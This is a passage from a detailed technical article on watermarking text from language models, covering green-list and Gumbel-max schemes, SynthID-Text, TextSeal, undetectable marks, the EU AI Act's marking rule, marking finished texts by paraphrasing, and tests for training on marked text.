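2. It feeds the key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function. The output looks random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always give the same output.
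3. It uses that output to split the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. It adds a fixed bias δ to the logit of every green token.
5. It turns the new logits into probabilities and draws the next token.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists from the text alone, without the model or the prompt, and count the green tokens.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e^δ. If the green tokens had a total probability of A and the red ones B, the chance of a green token becomes

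e^δ × A / (e^δ × A + B),

a formula that *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) derives. With δ = 2, e^δ is about 7.4. If only "overcast" is green, its chance rises from 30 to 76 per cent, while "grey" falls from 50 to 17 and "windy" from 20 to 7.

A different key would make different words more likely, but the effects don't cancel out. Across all eight ways of colouring the three words, "grey" comes up 46 per cent of the time on average, "overcast" 31 per cent and "windy" 23 per cent. The scheme makes the model's most likely words a little rarer and its unlikely ones a little more common.

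The simplest version forbids red tokens, so the model may be unable to write "Obama" after "Barack". A finite δ mostly avoids this. Suppose "Mathematica" has a probability of 99 per cent after "Principia", and half of the remaining 1 per cent belongs to green tokens. If "Mathematica" is green, its probability rises to 99.4 per cent; if it is red, its probability falls to 96 per cent. On average, the chance of a green token here is about 52 per cent instead of 50, so this word adds almost nothing to the watermark. But when "Mathematica" is red, a wrong word becomes four times as likely, and in a sentence that states a fact, that harm outweighs the small gain in detectability.

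A larger δ makes the mark easier to detect but distorts the text more, as *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) explains. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried several values on about 500 news-like texts of 200 tokens each. Their green list held half the vocabulary, and they set the threshold so that about three in 100,000 unmarked texts should pass it. They detected 77 per cent of the marked texts with δ = 1, 98 per cent with δ = 2 and nearly all with δ = 5. The ones they missed were mostly texts with little entropy, such as passages the model had memorised or lines of dates and times in a fixed format.

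Park, Park and colleagues, in *WaterMod*, attribute much of the damage to the random split, because it can put every good word on the red list. Their program sorts the tokens by probability and puts the even and odd ranks on separate lists. In "The police say the man was …", the model ranks "detained", "caught", "arrested" and "jailed" close together, so each list gets some of them. When the model gives one word nearly all the probability, the program usually favours the list that contains it. However, the detector has to run the model again to recover the ranks, and these depend on a prompt that the detector seldom has.

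### Gumbel-max

Aaronson's method keeps the model's probabilities and replaces only the random draw from them. Aaronson described it in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, when the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had already built a prototype. For each candidate token v, the program feeds v, the last few tokens and the key into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number r_v between 0 and 1. The program then picks the token with the largest r_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for v.

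| Next word | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6^2 = 0.36 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9^3.33 ≈ 0.70 |
| windy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5^5 ≈ 0.03 |

The model writes "overcast" even though "grey" was more likely, because the number for "grey" was too low. An unlikely token has a large exponent, which shrinks its value, so it is chosen only if its number is very close to 1. A token with a probability of one in a thousand would have needed a number above 0.9996 to beat "overcast".

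It isn't obvious that this odd rule gives each word its proper share, but the proof is short. The largest r^(1/p) belongs to the token with the smallest

t_v = −ln(r_v) / p_v.

In the example these values are 1.02, 0.35 and 3.47. If r_v is a random number between 0 and 1, t_v behaves like the wait for a bus that turns up at random, on average p_v times a minute. The chance that the bus has still not come after t minutes is e^(−p_v × t). The probability that v's bus comes before all the others is therefore

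∫ p_v e^(−p_v × t) × (product of e^(−p_u × t) over all other tokens u) dt = ∫ p_v e^(−t) dt = p_v,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The exponents combine to −t because the probabilities add up to 1. Over many keys, then, "grey" wins half the time, "overcast" 30 per cent and "windy" 20, exactly as in the unmarked model.

The mark is the tendency of winning tokens to have high numbers. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a distribution for the winner's number, and its average works out to 1/(1 + p), where p is the winning token's probability. For a winner with a probability of 0.3, the average is 0.77, well above the 0.5 expected in unmarked text. For "Mathematica", with a probability of 0.99, it is 0.5025, so that token gives the detector almost no evidence. Marking does not change the probabilities, so a wrong word still comes up there only once in a hundred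 times on average.

Anthropic expects computer code to carry less of a mark, since code often has to be exact. But Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of entropy, because a programmer can choose variable names and spacing, or write a+b as b+a. Both may be right if a long program has enough free choices in total but fewer per line than an essay.

Gumbel-max and the green list both depend on the last few tokens, and the designer must choose how many. With only one, the same lists recur often, which makes the text more repetitive and lets an attacker work out the lists by counting which words follow which. With five, changing a single token scrambles the lists for the next five. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend two or three for their basic scheme. Aaronson told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the OpenAI prototype used runs of five. He suggested that if you expect an editor to change one word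 in K, the runs should be as long as possible but shorter than K.

### What "distortion-free" leaves out

Researchers call a mark distortion-free if, averaged over keys, each token is chosen with the probability the model gave it. Gumbel-max meets this definition, but the green list does not.

A company, however, picks one key and keeps it rather than averaging over many. If a hundred people send the weather prompt to an unmarked model, about fifty get "grey", thirty "overcast" and twenty "windy". With Gumbel-max and the keyed numbers in the table, all hundred get "overcast", and the rest of their answers are identical too. Someone who asks for a new answer gets the same one again. Each answer is ordinary on its own, but comparing two of them reveals the mark.

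The same thing can happen inside a single text. If a run of tokens recurs, the keyed numbers recur too, so the model may pick the same next word again and get stuck in a loop. Sander and colleagues had a model solve 5,000 mathematics problems and kept only the solutions that were complete, correct and free of long repeated passages, and that a smaller model could still learn from. They kept 48.0 per cent of the unmarked solutions and 39.8 per cent of those marked with Gumbel-max, about a sixth fewer, even though Gumbel-max is distortion-free token by token. Loops are a likely cause of the drop.

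A stronger definition requires the probability of a whole answer to stay the same. A program can meet this definition by keeping a list of the contexts it has already used in an answer and making an ordinary random draw when one repeats. This prevents the loops but doesn't help a user who sends the same prompt twice.

Much of the public criticism of Anthropic's announcement was about distortion, and some of it described the wrong algorithm. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) refers to "randomized weights given to words on the green and red lists". That describes Kirchenbauer's scheme, which does push a model away from its most probable words. Anthropic uses a method in the same family as Aaronson's, and compares it to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die.

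404 Media objected that even a choice between synonyms affects what a sentence means. This is true of human writing, and it is a good reason to be careful when replacing words in a finished text. But a language model already chooses at random between words like "grey" and "overcast" when it writes without a watermark, so the objection applies to its unmarked text as well.

### Undetectable marks and what they cost

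Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set a much higher standard. A tester has access to the unmarked model and a second model that may or may not be marked. The tester can send any number of prompts, repeat prompts, and choose each one based on earlier answers. The mark is undetectable if no tester, in a feasible amount of time, can do more than negligibly better than chance at telling whether the second model is marked. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that every undetectable mark is distortion-free but some distortion-free marks are detectable, and counts both Kirchenbauer's scheme and Aaronson's as detectable.

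To meet the standard, Christ and colleagues must ensure that keyed numbers never repeat, even for the same prompt. They write each token as a string of zeros and ones (17 are enough for GPT-4's vocabulary) and generate these bits one at a time.

1. At first the program draws each bit with ordinary randomness. It adds up −log₂ of the probability of every bit it draws, which measures how much chance has gone into the answer so far.
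2. When the sum reaches the security parameter λ, the program saves the bits written up to then as a label. Another answer is extremely unlikely to start with the same bits.
3. From then on it computes a number between 0 and 1 from the key, the label and the position of the bit. It writes a 1 if the number is no larger than the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise.
4. The detector doesn't know where the label ends, so it tries every possible opening of the text and checks whether the rest fits the keyed numbers suspiciously well.

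If a prompt has only one possible answer, the sum never reaches λ and the program adds no mark. Christ and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, because any change to such an answer would be detectable.

The guarantee requires long texts. Suppose λ is 128, a common choice in cryptography, and the text has 2 bits of entropy per token, with each token encoded in 17 bits. By the published threshold, the detector would then need about 145,000 tokens, more than most novels have. Aaronson's prototype needed a few hundred. A smaller λ or a more compact code for the tokens would reduce the 145,000, and Christ and colleagues list the gap as an open problem. For now, the construction is best seen as a proof that undetectable marks exist.

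Watermarking comes closest to steganography when the mark must be undetectable. Christ and colleagues note that applying Hopper, Langford and von Ahn's definition of secrecy for hidden messages to a chatbot gives undetectability. In most of that earlier work, the sender can only sample from the channel and has to assume that it is varied enough to hide a message. A company that runs a chatbot sees every probability the model assigns and can wait until the text has involved enough randomness to hide the mark. However, its detector gets the text without the prompt, while some steganographic methods let the receiver use the same model and the same probabilities as the sender.

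As with hidden messages, the guarantee covers only how closely the marked text resembles the model's other writing. If the unmarked model overuses the word "quietly", one of Anthropic's examples of a habit that gives AI text away, the marked model will overuse it too.

### SynthID-Text and the test on Gemini

Google's SynthID-Text keeps some real randomness in each choice. In its simplest form, the program draws two candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities. It uses the key and the last few tokens of the text to assign a 0 or a 1 to every possible next token, and it chooses a candidate with a 1 over one with a 0. If both candidates have the same value, it picks one at random.

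Suppose "grey" has a 0 and the other two words have a 1. "Grey" then wins only if both candidates are "grey", which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent. An equally likely key gives "grey" a 1 and the others a 0. With that key, "grey" wins if at least one candidate is "grey", which happens 75 per cent of the time. The average is 50 per cent, the word's original probability. Every key has an equally likely counterpart with the zeros and ones swapped, so the method is distortion-free in the same sense as Gumbel-max, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. The real program runs a tournament of several rounds, with new zeros and ones in each. More rounds leave a stronger mark but reduce variety.

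Google's *Nature* paper of October 2024 also reported a test on about 20 million Gemini responses. Some users got marked text and others got unmarked text, and Google compared how often each group clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. According to Anthropic's summary, the difference was not statistically significant, and raters who saw marked and unmarked answers side by side found no difference in quality either. This was the first test of a text mark on such a scale. It is good evidence that the mark didn't annoy people, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because a user who doesn't notice a mistake won't click thumbs down for it.

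### TextSeal

In May 2026 Sander and colleagues at Meta presented TextSeal, a version of Gumbel-max that can give more than one answer to the same prompt. It has two keys. Before each token the program picks one at random, by default the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent, and then applies the usual rule with that key.

This restores only limited variety. Two runs on the same prompt use the same key for a given token with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so their first ten tokens will be identical at least 14 per cent of the time. If the program chose evenly between the keys, the figure could fall to 0.1 per cent, but the mark would be weaker. Aaronson had suggested on AXRP leaving some tokens to ordinary chance, which also adds variety but weakens the mark. Sander and colleagues accept that TextSeal reduces diversity, and that this may matter to someone who asks for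 twenty ideas or has a program pick the best of many answers.

The detector gives more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible choices. It estimates the entropy at each token with a second, smaller model, and in one test this weighting lowered the median p-value from about one in 63,000 to one in 1.6 million. The detector also searches for marked passages inside longer documents. When Sander and colleagues put a marked answer of 400 tokens into unmarked Wikipedia text, a test of the whole document no longer detected the mark at around 4,000 tokens. The search still found the passage in a document of 12,000 tokens, with a p-value below one in 10,000. It also worked when the answer was cut into three pieces, but not when it was cut into five pieces of about 80 tokens each.

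Watermarks in short answers remain difficult to detect. In a test on questions in five languages, with answers averaging about 150 tokens, the detector found 63 per cent of the marked texts at a threshold that wrongly flags one unmarked text in a thousand.

To assess quality, Sander and colleagues collected 6,000 pairs of answers, one marked and one unmarked, showed each pair to three people with native fluency and postgraduate education, and took the majority vote.

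| Language | Marked answer preferred | Unmarked preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 124 | 146 | 1,730 |
| Arabic | 201 | 181 | 618 |
| Chinese | 84 | 74 | 842 |
| Hindi | 91 | 89 | 820 |
| Japanese | 143 | 130 | 727 |
| All | 643 | 620 | 4,737 |

None of the differences is significant, but a small study can miss a real difference, so Sander and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out a gap of five percentage points or more. They could rule it out for the whole set and for every language except Arabic, where the test narrowly failed. Since each rater judged one pair at a time, the study could not detect the loss of variety.

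### Accuracy, refusals and longer reasoning

People who compare two fluent answers may not notice that one contains an error, so Sander and colleagues also ran twelve standard tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and common sense, at two temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, and a higher one leaves more room for the mark. At the lower temperature, average accuracy was 70.6 per cent both with and without the mark. At the higher one, it was 69.1 per cent with the mark and 69.3 per cent without it.

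Code was the exception. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the marked model scored 93.3 per cent against the unmarked model's 97.0 at one temperature, and 94.5 against 98.2 at the other, a difference of six tasks each time. In every task that only the marked model failed, it wrote a correct function but left out a line that imports a standard tool the function needs. Sander and colleagues repeated some of the tests with other keys and random seeds, and concluded that the differences are within the normal variation.

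That may well be right, but it is only partly reassuring for a company with a single key. Answers to programming tasks tend to begin with the same few tokens, so the keyed numbers that follow are the same every time. If they favour skipping the import line, the model will keep skipping it. Another key might favour including it, and the average over keys would be perfect. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the pattern of errors and would be easy to test. A company could run its usual tests with several candidate keys and discard those that do badly.

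Sander and colleagues tested watermarking in five languages with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The marked model refused 0.7 per cent of questions, compared with 0.6 per cent for the unmarked model. It answered in the wrong script 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent for the unmarked model. Neither difference is significant.

The marked model wrote about 16 per cent more reasoning before it answered, 240 tokens on average instead of 207. Sander and colleagues attribute the increase to chance, but it appeared in all five languages. If the mark had no effect, all five would move in the same direction only one time in sixteen. This is too weak to prove an effect, but users often pay for reasoning by the token, so a larger test would be worthwhile.

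### Who marks text, and what the law requires

OpenAI had a working prototype in 2022 but didn't use it. According to Aaronson, its leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike the mark and switch to a competitor that didn't use one. This gave each company a reason to wait for the others, and Aaronson hoped California would solve the problem by requiring all of them to use marks. The state's law covers images, sound and video but exempts text. China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

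The European Union's rule has had the clearest effect. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026). The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems launched earlier. According to The Free Press Journal, it applies wherever marking is technically feasible. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Anthropic signed the code in July 2026 and reports about 190 signatories, including several other large AI companies.

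Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* calls Anthropic the first major laboratory to implement the requirement for text. Google had been marking Gemini's text since 2024, before the requirement existed, and Aaronson reports that OpenAI now suggests it will follow.

Anthropic at first announced text marks only for future models and promised to add older ones. By December 2026, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text marks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to Europe. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the temperature or two related settings. At a temperature of zero, a model always takes the most likely token, which leaves no random choice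 for a distortion-free mark to use.

The mark shows that Claude chose the words, which doesn't make Claude the text's author. A translation by Claude carries a full mark even if a person wrote the original, while light proofreading leaves almost none. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own releases could put an AI signature on them.

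Instead of marking text, a company could store everything its model writes and search the archive on request. Aaronson considered this in 2022 and thought it might be necessary in serious criminal cases. But a search could reveal what other people had asked the model. It would also match texts that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

Access to the detectors is limited too. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and some other organisations, and plans to open it further. Google has restricted its own so heavily that Aaronson complains it is of little use to teachers. If a company published its key, anybody could check a text, but a cheat could also keep editing an essay until the detector no longer flagged it, and a malicious person could put the company's mark on something its model never wrote.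 As long as each company keeps its own key, a teacher with a suspicious essay has to ask every company separately.

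## Marking a finished text by having a model rewrite it

A chatbot's watermark is added while the model chooses its words, so the same method can't be applied directly to a market report that an analyst has already finished. The publisher can instead give the report to a language model and ask for a new version with the same content. The model then chooses every word again, and a program can put a mark into those choices. This leaves far more room for a mark than ten pairs of wordings, but any sentence in the report may change.

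### Training one network to hide bits and another to read them

Researchers first tried this with networks that did nothing else. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2020), in *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, trained three of them together on about two million words of Wikipedia. The first takes a passage and four bits and writes a new version of the passage. The second sees only the new version and tries to read the bits. The third tries to tell new versions from ordinary passages. Training adjusts the first two networks to make a weighted sum as small as possible:

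L = w₁ × L_text + w₂ × L_bits + w₃ × L_notice.

L_text grows as the new version differs more from the original, L_bits grows when the second network decodes the bits incorrectly, and L_notice grows when the third network correctly classifies the new version as altered.

The three goals conflict. A perfect copy of the original is ideal for L_text but carries no bits. Filling the text with strange words makes the bits easy to recover, but it also makes the changes easy to notice. Abdelnabi and Fritz had to give bit recovery about five times the weight of the other goals, because otherwise the first network learned to do little more than copy its input.

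Without the third network, the first one replaced "the" with rare names that the second network could easily detect, so "He was appointed the commanding officer" became "He was appointed Bunbury commanding officer". The full system, which was also trained to preserve meaning and grammar, mostly changed small words. Some of these changes were harmless, such as an airstrip built "on the ruins" instead of "at the ruins", but others produced broken English, such as "He is could present" for "He is also present". The second network read 97 per cent of the bits correctly from passages of 80 words.

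*REMARK-LLM* (Zhang, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) started from a network already trained to turn one text into another. It also writes several versions of a passage and keeps the one from which the reading network recovers the most bits. It hid 64 bits in 640 tokens and recovered 94 to 96 per cent of them, depending on the texts. At the same load, the older system got 62 to 68 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. REMARK-LLM's rewrites were looser, with BERTScores between 0.85 and 0.91, compared with about 0.95 for the older system.

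At a recovery rate of 95 per cent per bit, all 64 bits come out right only about 4 per cent of the time if errors are independent. A publisher with a thousand subscribers can still tell whose copy it has found by giving each subscriber a random 64-bit number and looking for the closest match. Two random numbers differ in about 32 places, so a copy with three or four wrong bits is still clearly closest to one subscriber's number.

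### Two paraphrasers with different habits

In *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) stored one bit per sentence. They trained two small language models to paraphrase in slightly different ways. The first model writes the next sentence to store a 0, and the second writes it to store a 1. A decoder then predicts which model wrote each sentence. Changing a word doesn't move the sentence boundaries, so the later bits stay in place.

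Training alternates between the decoder, which learns to tell the two models apart, and the paraphrasers, which receive a reward

r = λ_w × r_w + λ_s × r_s,

where r_w is the number of bits that the decoder reads correctly and r_s is the similarity between the new text and the original. Xu and colleagues kept λ_w at 0.1 and varied λ_s, which shows the trade-off between robustness of reading and fidelity in numbers.

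| Weight on similarity, λ_s | Bits read correctly | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 76.1% | 0.973 |
| 2.0 | 95.3% | 0.896 |
| 1.0 | 95.6% | 0.874 |
| 0.2 | 97.2% | 0.828 |

At a weight of 5, the paraphrasers stay so close to the original that the decoder is right only three-quarters of the time. Xu and colleagues used a weight of 1 in their main tests, but an editor would probably prefer 2, which keeps the text somewhat closer to the original with almost no loss in recovery. At a weight of 1, a text of 128 tokens held 5.6 bits on average. The two kinds of sentence are hard to tell apart without the decoder. A GPT model that had seen ten examples of each sorted new sentences correctly 57 per cent of the time.

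Learned systems like these have two drawbacks for a publisher. The secret is in the trained networks, so a publisher that suspects someone has obtained them has to train again instead of just picking a new key. And no formula gives the p-value of a single sentence or passage from the decoder's score alone, so the publisher has to measure false alarms on unmarked texts of the kind it will check. Xu and colleagues tested their system on several collections of chatbot answers, with a threshold that wrongly flags one unmarked text in 10,000. It detected 92 per cent of the marked texts in one collection and only 2 per cent in another, although it read about 96 per cent of the bits correctly in both. Presumably a few unmarked texts in the second collection scored higher than almost all the marked ones.

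Recovery rates also vary widely from one study to the next. Zhang and colleagues reported 89 to 96 per cent for 8 bits in 80 tokens, but Xu and colleagues got 70 per cent when they ran the same system on news texts of 128 tokens.

### Waterfall and the general-purpose paraphraser

Lau, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Waterfall*, did without special training. They asked an ordinary language model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to paraphrase an article, and changed its probabilities while it wrote. Before each token, the key and the last few tokens determine a secret order of the model's 32,000 tokens. The program then adds a wave to the logits:

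new logit of v = l_v + κ × φ(place of v in the secret order).

Here φ is the height of the wave and κ is its strength. Tokens near a crest become more likely and tokens near a trough less likely. The detector rebuilds the secret order for each token of a suspect text and checks whether the tokens cluster near the crests. In unmarked text they are spread evenly. A wave that is high for one half of the order and low for the other would amount to a green list.

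Waves of different frequencies don't disturb one another, so the frequency can carry a number from 1 to 31,999, or almost 15 bits. Lau and colleagues recovered the right number 48 per cent of the time from a single article and 99 per cent of the time from five articles with the same number.

Waterfall reached an AUROC of 0.992 on news articles of about 400 tokens, with a similarity of 0.887 to the originals. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. On the same articles, the word swaps of Yoo and colleagues reached 0.988 with a similarity of 0.998. If nobody edits the marked text, rewriting therefore improves detection very little and changes the text far more. But after another model had paraphrased the articles, Waterfall still had an AUROC of 0.88, while the word swaps had 0.36, which is worse than guessing. ChatGPT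 also rated the rewritten articles as more fluent than those with swapped words, which contained mistakes that the similarity score had missed.

### Rewriting in four steps

*Waterfall* tried one marking scheme, mainly with one paraphraser for prose. Fernandez and colleagues compared many combinations. Their method has four steps.

1. Split the text into sentences or paragraphs.
2. Give each piece to a language model with an instruction to rephrase it and keep its meaning, style and structure. The model also sees some of the text it has already rewritten, so that the pieces fit together.
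3. Choose each new token with a generation-time watermark, for example by favouring green tokens.
4. To read the mark, recompute the keyed values for every piece, add up the scores and calculate a single p-value.

Adding up the scores from several pieces makes a weak mark usable. If 60 of 100 tokens in one piece are green, the p-value is about 3 in 100, which is not enough to show that the piece is marked. Three such pieces together have 180 green tokens out of 300, and the p-value falls to about 3 in 10,000.

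Fernandez and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on 100 passages from Dickens, each about 200 tokens long. They used 17 open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters and reported the median over the passages. They discarded any rewrite more than 25 per cent shorter or longer than the original, and left out every setting in which more than 30 per cent of the rewrites failed this test. This is a fair way to compare marking schemes, but it makes the results look better than they would be for a publisher, who still needs to mark the discarded passages. A median also doesn't show how well the method works on the worst paragraph in a report.

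With ordinary random sampling, Gumbel-max gave the best balance between quality and strength of the mark. Its main fault in a chatbot is that the same prompt always gets the same answer, but this hardly matters here, since the publisher needs only one marked version. An editor who dislikes the result, however, must change the key, prompt or settings to get a different one.

The other schemes caught up when the program could look ahead. Normally a model picks one token at a time, so a green token may lead to an awkward sentence. Beam search keeps several unfinished versions of the passage, extends each with several possible tokens, and drops all but the most probable. This may be too slow for a chatbot company, but a publisher can wait a few minutes. Beam search improved the green list, SynthID-Text and two related schemes. It worked best when the program ranked the versions by the marked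 probabilities, which include the preference for green tokens, rather than by the model's original ones. Gumbel-max can't benefit because it leaves no alternatives to search.

### Why a better model leaves a weaker mark

Fernandez and colleagues found that larger models preserve the meaning better but leave weaker marks, and that only small models reached the highest strengths. This only partly supports Lau and colleagues, who expected their method to improve as language models improve. A large model that is given the original and has to keep its meaning usually assigns a high probability to one next word. This low entropy helps keep the paraphrase faithful, but it limits how much the key can affect the choice of words. Entropy was so low in the Gemma 3 models that even the smallest of them seldom produced a strong mark.

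The publisher can strengthen the mark by raising the temperature or, in a green-list scheme, using a larger bias, but both make the model choose less probable words more often. A publisher should therefore start with the model whose rewrites the author finds acceptable and measure how strong a mark it leaves, rather than starting from a target p-value.

Fernandez and colleagues tried having the detector ignore tokens where the model had no choice, using a range of entropy thresholds. Most settings gained little, and none gained more than 20 per cent. One likely reason is that the detector doesn't have the original text, so it may treat a word as a free choice when the paraphraser was following the original.

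### Long reports

A model that rewrites a long text in one go tends to summarise it. Fernandez and colleagues compared rewriting in one go with rewriting in pieces of 500 tokens, where the model also saw up to 1,000 tokens of its earlier output. They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and averaged the results over five Dickens excerpts of each length. A length ratio of 1 means the rewrite is as long as the original.

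| Tokens in the original | Length ratio, one pass | Length ratio, in pieces | Similarity, one pass | Similarity, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1,500 | 1.15 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 2,500 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 4,000 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

There are only five excerpts and the figures are erratic, but the advantage of rewriting in pieces is clear at 4,000 tokens. Even with this method, the text lost 14 per cent of its length. A market report shortened that much has probably lost some facts, and the editor can't tell which ones from a similarity of 0.91.

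The mark, however, was far stronger than necessary. The average p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹⁸ for 4,000 tokens rewritten in pieces, and about 10⁻¹⁹ for 500 tokens. The publisher could therefore rewrite a single 500-token passage and leave seven eighths of the report as the analyst wrote it. Testing only that passage in a leaked copy would still give overwhelming evidence. A thief who copies only the other pages would have an unmarked copy, so the passage should be one that nobody would leave out, such as the summary at the front.

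### Where the room runs out

Fernandez and colleagues tested rewriting on computer code, where a rewrite has to be exactly right. They had Llama models rewrite 1,138 short programming solutions with Gumbel-max, then ran each rewrite through the tests for the original. The table gives the results at a high temperature, 1.4. A detection means a p-value below 0.001.

| Parameters | Rewrites that pass their tests | Passing rewrites detected |
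|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 53% | 13% |
| 8 billion | 71% | 29% |
| 70 billion | 90% | 0% |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, only about one rewrite in five both works and carries a detectable mark. The 70-billion-parameter model's code nearly always works, but the median p-value of its working rewrites is 0.36, compared with 0.5 for unmarked code. Lowering the smaller model's temperature works better than using the larger model. At a temperature of 1.0, 92 per cent of the smaller model's rewrites work, and their mark is slightly stronger than the larger model's.

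Most of these programs are very short, and longer ones would provide more evidence. If every function added as much evidence as the median one, reaching a p-value of 0.001 would take about two functions from the 8-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 1.4, and about twelve at 1.0. It would take nearly eighty from the 70-billion-parameter model.

The rewrites that still work carry the mark mainly in names and comments, which don't affect how the code runs. In one of them, the variables "number", "verdict" and "divisor" became "n", "result" and "i". At high temperatures, the renaming can become excessive. A function that finds the path with the lowest total through a grid was given variables called "databaseOfDiscountedValues" and "RatingsColumns". The mark was very strong, with a p-value of 8 × 10⁻¹¹, but the function no longer worked. Broken code often inflates detection rates, so Fernandez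 and colleagues also report the rates for working code alone. *Waterfall* reported better results on code, with 97 per cent of its rewrites passing, but Lau and colleagues used a more lenient score that allows ten attempts per problem.

Contracts and recipes, like code, depend on exact wording, but they have no tests to catch a rewrite that changes the meaning. In "Bake for 25 minutes at 180 degrees", a model can change "bake" to "cook" and not much else. A recipe usually also has an introduction about where the dish comes from, and the publisher can have the model rewrite only that. A contract has less text that can safely be reworded. A careful drafter repeats the same term in every clause so that nobody can argue that two words mean two things, while a paraphraser tends to vary the terms. If the publisher locks the defined terms, amounts, dates and every "shall" and "may", a good model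 will have few choices left for carrying the mark. If the publisher doesn't lock them, an error may go unnoticed until the parties are in court. *TRACE* (2026), which marks the shapes of printed characters instead, argues that methods that alter the content are a poor fit for legal documents, medical records and academic publications. This seems right for contracts, and a digital signature or a mark in the layout is safer, although retyping the text removes both.

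*Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that marks a language model's finished output by swapping words instead of rewriting sentences. To protect exact details, the program automatically finds names, times and places and leaves them unchanged. For other nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, a small language model proposes synonyms that fit the context, and a tournament like SynthID-Text's uses the key to pick one. A trained detector found 98.2 per cent of the marked texts.

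The average BERTScore was 0.983, but a text can score that high even when its meaning has changed. Baral's French legal sentences scored 0.982 on a version of the same measure after a one-word change reversed their meaning. In an example that Dang and colleagues present as a success, a shop's discounts on "home appliances" become discounts on "home accessories". This would misinform a customer who wants a washing machine, even though no name or number has changed.

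### Languages other than English

How strongly a text can be marked while keeping its meaning also depends on how well the paraphrasing model knows the language. Fernandez and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite Wikipedia paragraphs in four languages and kept 1,000 rewrites of 400 to 600 tokens. When they raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 to get a stronger mark, similarity to the original fell from 0.960 to 0.946 in English, from 0.949 to 0.921 in Spanish, from 0.946 to 0.911 in French and from 0.908 to 0.836 in Russian.

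The comparison isn't quite even, because at a temperature of 1.2 the mark was much stronger in the other three languages than in English. But the Russian texts at 1.0 had a weaker mark than the English ones at 1.2 and still scored only 0.888. Some of the gap is already there at 0.8, where the Russian mark has little strength. Fernandez and colleagues think the model may paraphrase Russian less well, or the similarity score may be less accurate for Russian. A publisher of Russian texts can't tell which from the score, and would need Russian readers to find out.

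### Finding the mark in a model trained on the text

A publisher may also want to know whether a company has trained a language model on its articles. The model rarely repeats an article word for word, but it may pick up patterns in its training texts. If green tokens appear unusually often after certain words in those texts, the model may also produce them more often after those words. Researchers call a mark radioactive when it leaves such traces in a model trained on marked text.

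Lau and colleagues tested this with abstracts of scientific papers. They gave each subject area its own key, as if it belonged to a separate owner, and marked 4,000 abstracts in each area by rewriting them. They then trained GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, further on the marked abstracts. They gave the trained model the first 50 tokens of an abstract, had it write 100 more, and checked those for the mark. After about 100 such prompts, the AUROC was 1.0, meaning that the test separated marked from unmarked cases without error. The test still separated them without error when the training data mixed texts from 100 owners.

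The test needs only the model's answers, so a publisher could run it on a chatbot without the company's help. But the conditions made detection easier, because the marked abstracts were the last thing the model learned, whereas a few thousand articles would be a tiny share of a large company's training data. The result shows that the method works for a model tuned on a particular collection, but it is weak evidence that a newspaper could detect whether a frontier model was trained on its articles.

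Fernandez and colleagues describe a more sensitive test for anyone who can see the model's predictions, such as those of a downloadable model. The owner feeds the marked text to the suspect model one token at a time and checks at each position whether the model's most likely next token is green. The owner counts each combination of preceding tokens only once, because the model might otherwise be copying a phrase from earlier in the text. If U positions remain and the model was not trained on marked text, the number of green predictions follows a binomial distribution with U trials and a probability of one half, which gives an exact p-value.

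The reliability of this test depends on the watermarking scheme. Fernandez and colleagues ran it on a model that had not trained on the marked text, using about 100,000 tokens of rewritten Dickens. With a green list, the p-value was 0.93 under ordinary sampling and 0.76 with beam search, so the test correctly found no evidence of training. With another scheme, WaterMax, the p-value was one in a million, which would have led to a false accusation against the company behind the model.

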